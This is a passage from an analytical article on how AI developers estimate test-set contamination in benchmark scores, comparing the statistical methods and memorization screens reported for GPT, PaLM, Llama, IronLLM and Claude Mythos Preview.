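Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. There is no contamination, and the contamination scores are random numbers. At any threshold fixed in advance, the EPG is zero on average. Its standard deviation follows from the formula for sampling without replacement, where p is the share of items flagged and N the number of items:

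SD = σ × √[p / ((1 − p)N)]

With random scores, the EPG moves like a random walk as the threshold falls and the flagged share grows. Its highest point averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation at the loosest threshold searched.

| Largest share flagged | Clean items left | SD of EPG at that threshold | Average of the largest EPG found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 200 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
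| 90% | 100 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The last column is approximate and slightly too high when few clean items remain. A developer who tries every threshold that flags up to 90% of items, then picks the one with the largest effect, would report an average inflation of about 3.5 points for a model that memorized nothing. The largest values tend to occur when few clean items remain, because the clean score varies most there.

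Accepting only significant results helps less than it seems to, because an ordinary significance test is designed for a single comparison. Medical researchers have made the same mistake when dividing patients by high and low levels of a tumor marker. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warns that choosing the dividing line with the smallest p-value raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%. A p-value of 0.002 from such a search is only as strong as an ordinary 0.05. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of brain tumors, correcting for the search raised the p-value from 0.0041 to 0.094.

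The z-score in ConTAM produces fewer false alarms than you would expect from Altman's figure, because it uses the same oversized standard error as the Llama 2 test. But the larger standard error doesn't remove the upward bias in the EPG. Meta doesn't say which significance test it used for Llama 3 or whether it corrected for the number of thresholds.

Some of Meta's estimates look fragile by this standard. Its confidence intervals imply that AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, had about 2,500 items, so a flagged share of 98% leaves only about 50 clean ones. At that threshold, chance alone would give the EPG a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, and the estimates for the three models are about 1.3, 2.9 and 2.5 times the standard deviation. For OpenBookQA, the ratios are between 2.3 and 2.9. None of these six estimates clearly reaches the ratio of about 3.1 that corresponds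 to Altman's p-value of 0.002.

*PrognoScan*, a database for testing whether gene activity predicts patients' survival, corrects its p-values for the search and excludes any dividing line with less than 10% of patients on one side. The same limit would remove the first four and last three rows of the Llama 3 table. Another remedy is to choose the threshold on half of a benchmark's questions and measure the EPG on the other half. That would eliminate the bias from chance, but not a bias from differences in difficulty.

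### How easy questions produce a large EPG

Chance can't explain the largest estimates in Meta's table. PIQA's EPG for the 405-billion-parameter model is about nine times its standard deviation, and BIG-Bench Hard's is more than twenty times. But a threshold chosen by its effect on scores can also pick out questions that were easier for reasons other than contamination.

Suppose again that a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions without having memorized any of them. This time, easier questions overlap more with the training data, perhaps because they use more common phrases. The model correctly answers 80% of the 200 questions with the highest contamination scores, then 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% of the next four groups of 200, respectively.

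| Threshold | Flagged | Clean score | EPG | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 67.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 65.0% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 62.5% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 60.0% | 10.0 | 3.1 |

The true inflation is zero in every row, but a developer who had fixed the threshold at 0.8 in advance would report an EPG of 2.5 points. Choosing the threshold with the largest EPG gives 10 points, and choosing the one with the highest z gives 7.5. The ConTAM plot would not reveal the mistake, because its line rises steadily, as it would if every newly flagged question were contaminated. Adding more questions would make the false result more statistically significant.

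Both selection rules also favor thresholds that flag a large part of the benchmark. If the subset gap is the same at every threshold, this happens regardless of how many items are really contaminated. In that case, the EPG grows in proportion to p, so it is largest when nearly everything is flagged. The z-score is proportional to p√(1 − p), which peaks when two-thirds of the items are flagged.

The BIG-Bench Hard results may show this kind of selection. The three models score 64%, 82% and 86% overall, but subtracting the EPG gives clean scores of about 38%, 46% and 45%. The clean items make up 5% of the benchmark, which is about the size of one average task out of the 23. If most of them come from one or two unusually hard tasks, the EPG would be large even without contamination. Meta doesn't list the clean items by task, so this is a guess.

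WorldSense has clearer signs of a selection difference. Its reasoning problems come from templates, and Singh and colleagues say that stock phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball" cause misleading matches. The EPG rises from −3.1 points for the smallest model to 3.9 for the largest. Memorized answers should not lower a score, so the negative value probably means the flagged problems were harder for the small model.

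Singh and colleagues describe how a model could show a large EPG on HellaSwag and PIQA without having memorized the test. On these benchmarks, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Common phrases in the correct answer raise both that probability and the item's contamination score under the overlap rule. In their data, matches within the answer alone were enough to identify the items on which models scored well. They doubt that all such matches should count as contamination. Li and colleagues' experiment with DCLM-baseline also supports this explanation, since deleting the matching text did not lower their model's HellaSwag score.

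### The rule on a model with known contamination

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the highest-z rule on a pair of models with 8 billion parameters each. The models had the same training data, except that the team inserted test items into one model's data. The other model's score therefore showed what the contaminated model would have scored without them. Each simulated test had 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The team scored each item by how well the contaminated model predicted its text, instead of measuring overlap.

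The rule usually flagged about 60% of the items, which is twice the true share and close to the two-thirds at which z peaks when the gap is constant. On MMLU with light contamination, the published score would have been wrong by about 1.8 points, while the clean score chosen by the rule was wrong by 7.4. When the contaminated items were the easy ones, the error grew from 0.5 points to 14.8.

The rule worked much better when contamination was heavy and unrelated to difficulty, reducing the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 2.1. But on PIQA and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks Meta highlighted, it was less accurate than making no correction, whatever the level of randomly assigned contamination. These errors don't transfer directly to Llama 3, because Meta used n-gram overlap, but they show that the rule can mislead even when contamination is real.

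### The case for ConTAM and its stated limits

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search over unsuitable measures could favor one that flags easy questions, so they restrict ConTAM to measures that plausibly capture contamination. They also think a measure chosen for the wrong reason is relatively unlikely to work across many benchmarks. The best measure was consistent across their models, and the best thresholds varied much less between models on the same benchmark (a standard deviation of 0.02) than between benchmarks (0.1).

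This consistency is good evidence that chance is not the main explanation. It is weaker evidence against a difference in difficulty. A question that is easy for one model is often easy for the others, so the same threshold would separate easy from hard questions for all of them. Common phrases could also have this effect on several benchmarks at once.

The results also remain correlational, and the method still needs enough items in both the clean and contaminated groups. Singh and colleagues recommend inspecting the items by hand when nearly all or nearly none of a benchmark is flagged. Meta nevertheless published estimates for four benchmarks with at least 95% of their items flagged.

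ConTAM also can't distinguish harmless contamination from a false match, because it treats any overlap that doesn't affect scores as a false positive. For the Pythia models, lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of some math and programming benchmarks, with no significant EPG. Singh and colleagues point out that the items might have been in the training data and the models too weak to benefit. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar case in a more capable model, where all of GSM8K had leaked into the data but training with the leaked material did not improve the GSM8K score. ConTAM would classify those matches as false positives, although the contamination was real.

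Researchers can use human labels to set the threshold without looking at scores. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, had two trained annotators judge whether each of 180 claims was contaminated, then chose the threshold that best matched their judgments. The better of its two similarity measures agreed with the annotators on 82.2% of the claims. A threshold chosen this way can't favor easy items just because they raise the EPG. But the flagged items may still be easier than the rest, so the same doubt applies to the size of the EPG.

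## Claude Mythos Preview: filtering coding tasks by signs of memorization

The GPT, PaLM and Llama reports all describe contamination checks that search the training data for text from the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, describes a check that examines the model's answers instead. Anthropic applied it to three versions of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and saw some signs of memorization in all three.

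Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue that programmers have already resolved in an open-source project. The model receives the issue description and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of code changes) that makes the code pass tests the model has not seen. The programmers' fix, called the gold patch, is public, so a model may have been trained on it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that engineers have reviewed, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in nine programming languages, and the public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder ones.

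### From patches to memorization probabilities

Anthropic's procedure has four steps:

1. An auditor, which is itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and gives it a memorization probability from 0 to 1. It looks for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or the same distinctive wording in a comment (a note that programmers leave for other programmers). Its instructions tell it to discount similarities that any competent solver would produce.

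2. A simpler, rule-based check flags patches that copy a lot of comment text from the gold patch.

3. Both detectors run on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A flag on any attempt by any model removes the problem for all three.

4. Anthropic calculates each model's pass rate on the remaining problems, and repeats this for auditor thresholds across the whole range from 0 to 1.

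The memorization probability replaces the contamination score, and the problems that remain after filtering are the clean subset. Publishing the results for every threshold avoids the bias that the Llama 3 method introduces by picking the threshold with the largest effect.

Judging the output has an advantage over searching the training data. If the model read a gold patch but retained nothing from it, the problem stays in the clean subset, where it doesn't inflate the score. But the split depends on how the models did on the test. GPT-3's rule could be applied before the model had answered any questions, whereas here a problem is flagged only if a model writes something like the gold patch, and a patch like that will usually pass.

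### A lead at every threshold

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over both older models at every threshold on all three benchmarks. With fewer than about 30 problems left, the curves became too unstable to interpret.

Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7 removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark and narrows the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column below subtracts the full 3.5 points, because Anthropic does not give a separate figure for each benchmark.

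| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The narrowing is the difference between the two models' EPGs, so dividing it by the share of problems flagged gives the difference between their subset gaps. If the lead narrows by 3.5 points with 15% of the problems flagged, Mythos Preview's lead is 23 points larger on the flagged problems than on the clean ones. With 8% flagged, it is 44 points larger.

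Anthropic also notes that as the filter relaxes and flagged problems return, Mythos Preview's pass rate stays about the same while the older models' rates fall. It writes that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve. It still concludes that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement. Later in the same section, it writes that memorization "does not explain" the improvement, but the evidence fits the earlier wording better.

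Anthropic also calls it conservative to remove problems that only an older model may have memorized, but removing them tends to widen Mythos Preview's average lead. If Opus 4.6 memorized a problem, it probably solved it, and Mythos Preview cannot be ahead on a problem that Opus 4.6 solved. The rule is still fair because it compares the models on the same problems.

The Pro figures have an unexplained discrepancy. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 blog post comparing the model with its competitors, reports that Anthropic's chart implies a score of 84.8% on Pro with no problems removed, while the results table gives 77.8%. According to Anthropic's caption, the two should match.

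### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores by February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests are flawed, and models have trained on the solutions.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

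The first evidence of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the results don't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorized.

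The two problems make each other worse, because memorization helps most when the tests require a detail missing from the description.

*How good is Mythos?* uses the audit to question Anthropic's conclusion. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of Verified, so a model that solved none of them would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 problems and must have solved at least 51 of the flawed ones. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is 13.1 points, 10.3 of which are above the 83.6% ceiling.

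The ceiling is not strict, since OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a strong model might guess a required name from the project's conventions. But with more than 50 such successes, memory probably contributed to some. This argument doesn't apply to Pro, where Mythos Preview's lead is much larger. OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement because the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

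### Dupree's simulation

*How good is Mythos?* also describes a blog post by K. Matthew Dupree, who argues that Anthropic's reasoning contains an error. If the auditor is sometimes wrong, a model whose entire gain comes from memorization could still appear to have made real progress. The accompanying code, posted by kmdupr33 in *anthropic-error*, simulates 500 problems. "Opus" solves about 80% of them. "Mythos" gives the same answers, except that it also solves, by memorization, half of the problems Opus failed. It therefore scores about 90%, although it is no better at programming.

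The detector starts by giving each problem a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9. Memorized solutions get an extra 0.1 to 0.65, with the total capped at 0.9, so the detector is informative but makes many mistakes. The simulated lead barely changes as the filter becomes stricter, which seems to confirm the objection.

The program filters each model's problems by that model's own memorization probabilities, while Anthropic removes a flagged problem from every model's score. This difference produces most of the remaining lead. Suppose the detector were perfect and removed exactly the 50 memorized problems from Mythos's list. Mythos would have solved 400 of the remaining 450, or 88.9%. Opus would still be scored on all 500 and get 80%, so Mythos would lead by almost 9 points even with no memorized solutions left.

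The average results under both rules follow from the probabilities in the code:

| Threshold | Problems left for Mythos | Lead, each model filtered separately | Lead, problems removed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 245 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Under Anthropic's rule, the false lead would mostly disappear, so the simulation does not show that Anthropic's method fails with a detector like this one. If anything, it shows how Anthropic's curves should have looked if memorization explained everything and the auditor worked moderately well.

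### Memorization that the auditor misses

The objection still holds for a worse detector. Let M be the share of problems that the newer model solves only from memory, and assume it otherwise does exactly as well as the older one. If a share k of all problems survives the filter, and a share k(M) of the memorized ones, then:

remaining lead = M × k(M) / k

If the auditor's scores are unrelated to memorization, k(M) equals k and the lead stays the same at every threshold. A stable lead is therefore evidence against memorization only if the auditor can recognize memorized solutions. Anthropic calls the 0.7 threshold a high-recall setting, meaning it should catch most memorized solutions, but reports no error rates for the auditor.

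The published figures imply that memorization could explain Mythos Preview's whole lead over Opus 4.6 only if the auditor missed about two-thirds of the memorized solutions on Verified and about 77% on Pro. The Verified estimate assumes that Mythos Preview solves every problem Opus 4.6 solves, plus about 66 more. It also assumes that the filter removes 50 problems and narrows the lead by the full 3.5 points, to 9.6% of the remaining 450. About 43 of the 66 extra solutions would then survive the filter.

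Smaller failures by the auditor would still matter. If all 22 of the removed solutions were memorized and the auditor catches only half of such cases, then about 45 of the 66, or two-thirds of the lead on Verified, came from memory. Memorization would then be the main explanation for the lead. This is close to a worst case, because some of the removed solutions were probably not memorized and the lead on Verified may have narrowed by less.

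Results at stricter thresholds are better evidence for Anthropic. *How good is Mythos?* estimates from the chart that the median memorization probability on Verified is 35%, so a threshold of 0.35 removes about half the problems. Mythos Preview still has a substantial lead on the rest. If that lead came from memory, many memorized solutions would have to look almost nothing like the gold patch. This is possible because a model may remember which file to change or what a parameter is called and write the rest of the code itself. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` was of this kind. OpenAI noticed it in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's auditor does not examine.

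*How good is Mythos?* suggests testing memory more directly by asking the model to explain the fix from the problem description alone, without the code. Another option is to give it the first sentence of a description and ask for the rest. OpenAI's questioning works similarly. Such tests can detect knowledge that isn't visible in a patch, but they don't show whether the model needed that knowledge to solve the problem.

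### Correct patches that resemble the gold patch

The auditor can also flag solutions that a model worked out itself, because two correct solutions to the same problem often look alike. In one Verified problem, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The gold patch fixes this by changing the last symbol of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two places. A programmer who had never seen the gold patch could easily write the same fix. Since the memorized and independently written patches would be identical, any threshold will either miss models that memorized the fix or flag models that worked it out.

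Clean scores also fall when the filter flags solutions that resemble the reference solution but weren't memorized. Suppose one model solves 450 of 500 problems and another solves 400 of those 450, all without memorization. A strict filter flags half of the problems the first model solved, including half of those the second solved, and none of the rest. The first model solved 225 of the remaining 275 problems, or 81.8%, and the second solved 200, or 72.7%. Both scores drop by more than 7 points although neither was inflated, while the lead shrinks only from 10 points to 9.1.

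Anthropic's curves look different because the older models do better when the filter removes flagged problems, so those problems must have been harder for them than the rest. Memorization by Mythos Preview would explain this, but so could narrow tests. If the tests require a particular function name, most models fail, and any patch that passes has to share that name with the gold patch, whether the model remembered the name or guessed it.

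Checking every attempt adds more false alarms. Suppose each of the three models makes five attempts at a problem, and an honest patch has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.7. If the attempts are independent, the filter will remove 14% of the problems even though no model has memorized anything. That is within the 8% to 15% that Anthropic removed. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

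The scores on Pro also raise doubts about the auditor. *How good is Mythos?* reports a median memorization probability of 42% on Pro, higher than on Verified, although OpenAI had found Pro to be much less contaminated. Either Claude's training data contained more of Pro than expected or the auditor's estimates are unreliable. Pro's patches are longer and change several files, so the auditor has more text in which to find a suspicious match.

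Even when the filter correctly flags memorization, the memorization may not have inflated the score. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. The filter would remove this problem even though the model had apparently already solved it on its own.

### Evidence from other tests

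Anthropic supports its conclusion with similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. This could be much stronger evidence than the filter, because it doesn't depend on the auditor. But the contamination section doesn't name these benchmarks or give their scores, so readers can't tell whether the gains were as large as on SWE-bench.

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad offers a public comparison outside coding. It took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorized the problems. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

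### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

Comparing clean and flagged items was hardly feasible for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had removed training images that closely matched test images, but a search for distinctive answers confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were still in the training data.

Anthropic therefore rewrote 100 items by hand, editing the question or the chart so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. A question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorized the original answer would get the rewritten item wrong. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals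 and 85.1% on the rewritten items.

Anthropic published the CharXiv score after concluding that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to it. The test makes a large effect unlikely. But since all three models improved, the new questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a few points of inflation.

Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images from sources such as university exams and textbooks. Many of its images were in the training data, mainly through textbooks and homework-help sites. Only a few questions involved charts or figures that Anthropic could easily rewrite, and testing only those would have given a biased result for the benchmark as a whole. OpenAI had likewise left out BIG-bench for GPT-4 after finding parts of it in the training data.

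### The system cards after April

Anthropic did not publish new filter curves in its next system cards. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports about 95% on Verified for both models and refers readers to the April card for the memorization screening. It also changes the description of Pro from having "no public ground-truth leakage" to "reduced" leakage, and reports a new CharXiv score without repeating the test with rewritten questions.

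In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a Verified score of 96.0% but left it out of the summary table, and its SWE-bench section no longer mentioned memorization screening. At that score, the model fails only 20 problems, so it must have solved at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found to be flawed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, dropped Verified without giving a reason in its SWE-bench section. It still reported Pro, but that section didn't mention screening either.

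The July card added DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Comparing Anthropic's figures for Pro and DeepSWE gives a rough check for contamination on Pro, though the table does not include Mythos Preview. Fable 5 leads the older Claude Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on Pro and 10.7 on DeepSWE, so its gain over that model does not seem to depend on public solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is 15.4 points behind Fable 5 on Pro but 3 points ahead on DeepSWE. Contamination could explain the reversal, but so could differences between the tasks or in how each developer ran its model.

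## One test question under each report's rule

Suppose a benchmark contains a 40-word question with 240 letters. Fifteen consecutive words from it, totaling 90 letters, also appear on one web page in the training data. The other 25 words match nothing, and the page doesn't contain the answer.

GPT-3's rule, which requires only one matching run of n words, flags the question. With n set at 13, the question contains 40 − 13 + 1 = 28 runs, and 15 − 13 + 1 = 3 of them lie inside the copied stretch.

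PaLM's rule doesn't flag the question, because only 8 of its 33 8-grams match. That gives a contamination score of 0.24, below the threshold of 0.7. The copied run would need to be 31 words long to reach the threshold. For PaLM 2, according to a survey of earlier rules by Singh and colleagues, Google flagged any match of 15 tokens in summarization tests and any match of 25 tokens in proficiency exams. If each word is one token, Google would flag the 15-word run in a summarization test but not in a proficiency exam.

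GPT-4's rule has about a 52% chance of flagging the question. The question has 240 − 50 + 1 = 191 possible 50-character strings, and 90 − 50 + 1 = 41 of them lie entirely inside the copied stretch. The chance that none of the three random samples is one of those 41 is (150/191)³, or 48%.

Llama 2's rule gives a score of 15/40, or 37.5%, again treating words as tokens. This falls between the 20% and 80% thresholds, so the question is both "not clean" and "not dirty". It counts as contaminated in one of Meta's comparisons and as uncontaminated in the other. The score assumes a minimum match length of 10 tokens, the shortest Meta tried. With a minimum of 20 or more, the copied run is too short to count and the score drops to zero.

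Llama 3's measure also gives 37.5%, but whether the question is flagged depends on the threshold Meta chose for the benchmark. The longest-match measure that Singh and colleagues recommend gives the same score, because there is only one match. Their best thresholds for that measure range from 0.05 to 0.23, all low enough to flag the question. For Natural Questions, they preferred the token-match measure, with a threshold of 0.40 for the smallest Llama 1 model and 0.35 for the largest Pythia model. The question would be clean for the Llama model but flagged for the Pythia model, even if both had trained on the same web page.

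For a 40-token question, most of the longest-match thresholds give the same result. A match must be at least 8 tokens long, which is 20% of the question, so any threshold below 0.2 flags the question for a single match. In practice, this is GPT-3's rule with a shorter minimum match.

Anthropic's check for Claude Mythos Preview is based on a model's answers, so it can't classify the question until a model has answered it. It also needs a long answer, because if the question were multiple-choice, a memorized "C" would look the same as one the model had worked out.

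### A reworded question and a famous passage

Now suppose the training data contains a forum post that asks the same question in different words and gives the answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that a sentence can be reworded so that no n-grams overlap. If the post shares no run of eight words or 50 letters with the original, the question scores zero under every text-matching rule above and goes into the clean subset, even though the model may have seen the answer.

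Embeddings can find such a post. Singh and colleagues tried a small embedding search and found it feasible, though it missed too many similar examples. They also warn that it may be hard to separate memorization from ordinary learning this way. A page that merely states a fact will look similar to a question about that fact, but learning the fact from that page is ordinary learning. An embedding search also needs a threshold, as *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes, so the developer still has to decide how similar two texts must be.

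A famous passage with a new question has the opposite problem. Suppose a test item has a well-known 280-word passage that appears in full in the training data, followed by a 20-word question written for the test. GPT-3's rule flags it. Under PaLM's rule, 273 of 293 8-grams match, for a score of 0.93. At six letters per word, GPT-4's three samples would all miss the passage only about 3 times in 10,000. Under Llama 2's rule, 280 of 300 tokens match, so the item is classed as dirty, and the longest-match score is also 0.93.

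All of these rules therefore flag an item whose question and answer are new, but miss the reworded question whose answer was in the training data. Requiring the answer to appear in the training data as well would help with some passages, but not with tests such as SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the passage.

### Several rules on the same data

Studies that apply several rules to the same data show how much the choice of rule matters. In their MMLU audit, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. Another 40.7% had some overlap, so flagging any overlap would have raised the share to 54.5%.

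They also tested six models on the same questions by hiding a word of the question or one of the wrong answers and asking the model to restore it. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. The figure probably overstates memorization, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Their baseline for guessing, 0.002%, assumes every word in the vocabulary is equally likely.

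*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* searched samples of four public training corpora for benchmark items, using GPT-3's, PaLM's and Llama 2's criteria. Under the GPT-3-style rule, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in nine of 12 benchmarks in each corpus. The highest figure was 11.25%, for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. GPT-3's own report had flagged 60% of BoolQ. One likely reason is that each sample contained at most a million documents, while the full DCLM, one of the four corpora, has 630 million. A low share of flagged items can mean that the developer searched very little of the data.

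The same study used the rule to check whether contamination explained the benefit of a new method for selecting training text. The method had raised a 1.34-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks by 4.13 points over random selection. Removing the flagged test items left the benefit almost unchanged, at 4.16 points. Removing the overlapping training documents and retraining reduced it to 3.40. The study attributes the changes in the models' scores after retraining to ordinary variation between runs.

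Searching for shorter matches can add many flags without finding any contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 12 groups of benchmarks. No run of 13 or 14 tokens matched, but an 8-gram search found 405 pairs of training and test tasks that shared shorter stretches. The team combined these with other near matches, removed duplicates, reviewed the remaining 190 pairs for meaning and judged none of them contaminated.

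Similarity thresholds can go wrong in the same way. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) compares eight rules for removing benchmark material from reinforcement-learning data. A review of sampled training items that a rule with a threshold of 0.80 removed found that 88% had been removed wrongly. The rule that required an exact match removed none of the 80 sampled items. The study concludes that judging each pair of training and test items individually works better than improving a single threshold.

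Some developers now filter their data this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that measures 8-gram and 13-gram overlap and compares embeddings. Pairs with a verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 or a semantic similarity of at least 0.75 go to Claude Opus 4.6, which decides whether the training item is contaminated. The 40-word question has a verbatim overlap of only 0.24 with 8-grams and 0.11 with 13-grams, so its web page would reach the judge only if the embeddings were similar enough. A reworded copy could also reach the judge that way. These filters remove training items before or between stages of training, but they don't show how much remaining contamination raised a score.

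### IronLLM's original and cleaned scores

At least one 2026 model report still compares scores before and after removing flagged test items. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, present a model from the carmaker Xpeng that is small enough, at 654 million parameters, to run inside a robot or car. They score the overlap of the question and the answer separately, using 5-grams for the question and giving rare ones more weight:

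contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They flag a test item if this score reaches 0.8 or if the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5, and settle borderline cases by hand and with special rules for each benchmark. In the 40-word question, 11 of the 36 5-grams match, which gives a contamination score of 0.23 if we ignore the extra weight for rare words. A perfect copy of the question without the answer scores only 0.75, so the formula alone never flags it. A famous passage would cause less of a problem under this rule than under the others.

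Yang and colleagues also look for reworded questions using embeddings, followed by a language-model judge and human inspection. They search only the data for fine-tuning, the later training on example conversations, so a reworded question in the 6.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data would still go unnoticed.

Without the flagged items, the model's score rose on five of eight benchmarks and fell on three. The largest rise was on MBPP, from 45.0 to 47.3, and the largest fall was on GSM8K, from 78.6 to 76.9. The report concludes that contamination had a limited impact on the results.

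The table of scores doesn't give the number of flagged items, so the subset gaps are unknown. On GSM8K, though, the gap is at most 23.1 points, because the model can't have scored above 100% on the flagged questions. Since the EPG is 1.7 points, at least 7% of the questions must have been flagged.

### Comparing results across reports

In the table of the reports' rules, "Not separately" means the report gives one overlap score or flag for the whole item, with no separate result for the answer.

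| Model | Unit matched | Threshold | Answer text checked | What is compared | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Run of 2 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | Any match | Not separately | Clean items and all items | No |
| PaLM | 8-gram | 70% of n-grams | Not separately | Clean items and all items | No |
| GPT-4 | Three random 50-character strings | Any match | No | Clean items and all items | No |
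| Llama 2 | Token in a run of more than 10 | 20% and 80% of tokens | Not separately | Four subsets, each with the whole benchmark | Z values |
| Llama 3 | Token in a matching 8-gram | Chosen for each benchmark | Not separately | Clean items and all items | Significance test for the threshold, but no error margin for the EPG |
| IronLLM | 5-gram, plus embeddings for fine-tuning data | 0.8 overall or 0.5 for the answer | Yes | Clean items and all items | No |
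| Claude Mythos Preview | The model's patch and the gold patch | Every value from 0 to 1 | Yes, the reference solution | Several models on the remaining problems | No error rates for the auditor |

Neither the share of flagged items nor the EPG can be compared across reports. On HellaSwag, GPT-3's rule flagged 1.5% of the items, Llama 2's 20% threshold flagged 26%, and Llama 3's rule flagged 85%. The EPGs for the largest models were 0.1, 2.5 and 14.3 points. Contamination may have increased between 2020 and 2024, but the rules also changed, and the EPG grows with the share of items flagged. The subset gaps differ much less, at 7.0, 9.5 and about 17 points. All three are positive, so the models did better on the flagged questions under every rule. Either memorization or easier questions could produce this similarity.

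Clean scores are even easier to misread, because each model's clean subset contains different questions. On all 10,042 HellaSwag questions, the largest Llama 2 model leads GPT-3 by about 3 points, 82.5% to 79.3%. On their clean subsets, the two models look almost equal, at 80.0% and 79.2%. Llama 2's clean subset leaves out a quarter of the benchmark, including many questions that were easy for it, while GPT-3's leaves out almost nothing.

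Some differences between the reports are only arithmetic. IronLLM's table subtracts the original score from the cleaned one, so its signs are opposite to the EPG's. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 tables give the change as a percentage of the overall score, so GPT-4's LSAT entry of 10.01% corresponds to an EPG of −7.6 points.

Models in the same report can be compared more safely when the same items are flagged for all of them, as with the two Llama 2 models or the three in Anthropic's SWE-bench analysis. A common rule for every developer would be hard to write because, according to Li and colleagues, what counts as contamination is partly subjective and test formats vary too much. Publishing a list of the flagged items would be simpler, and other developers could then remove the same questions and score their own models on the rest.

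## How many items a comparison needs

Most of the reports compare flagged and clean items without an error margin, but the published scores and item counts are usually enough to calculate one.

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the set, and the standard error measures how much it typically varies for that reason. For questions with right-or-wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a single score as √(p(1 − p)/n). Here p is the model's accuracy, not the share of items flagged, and n is the number of questions. For the difference between two separate sets of questions, the squares of the two standard errors add up. If n₁ items are flagged and n₂ are clean, the standard error (SE) of the subset gap is therefore:

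SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Dividing the gap by this SE gives the same value as the corrected Z for Llama 2.

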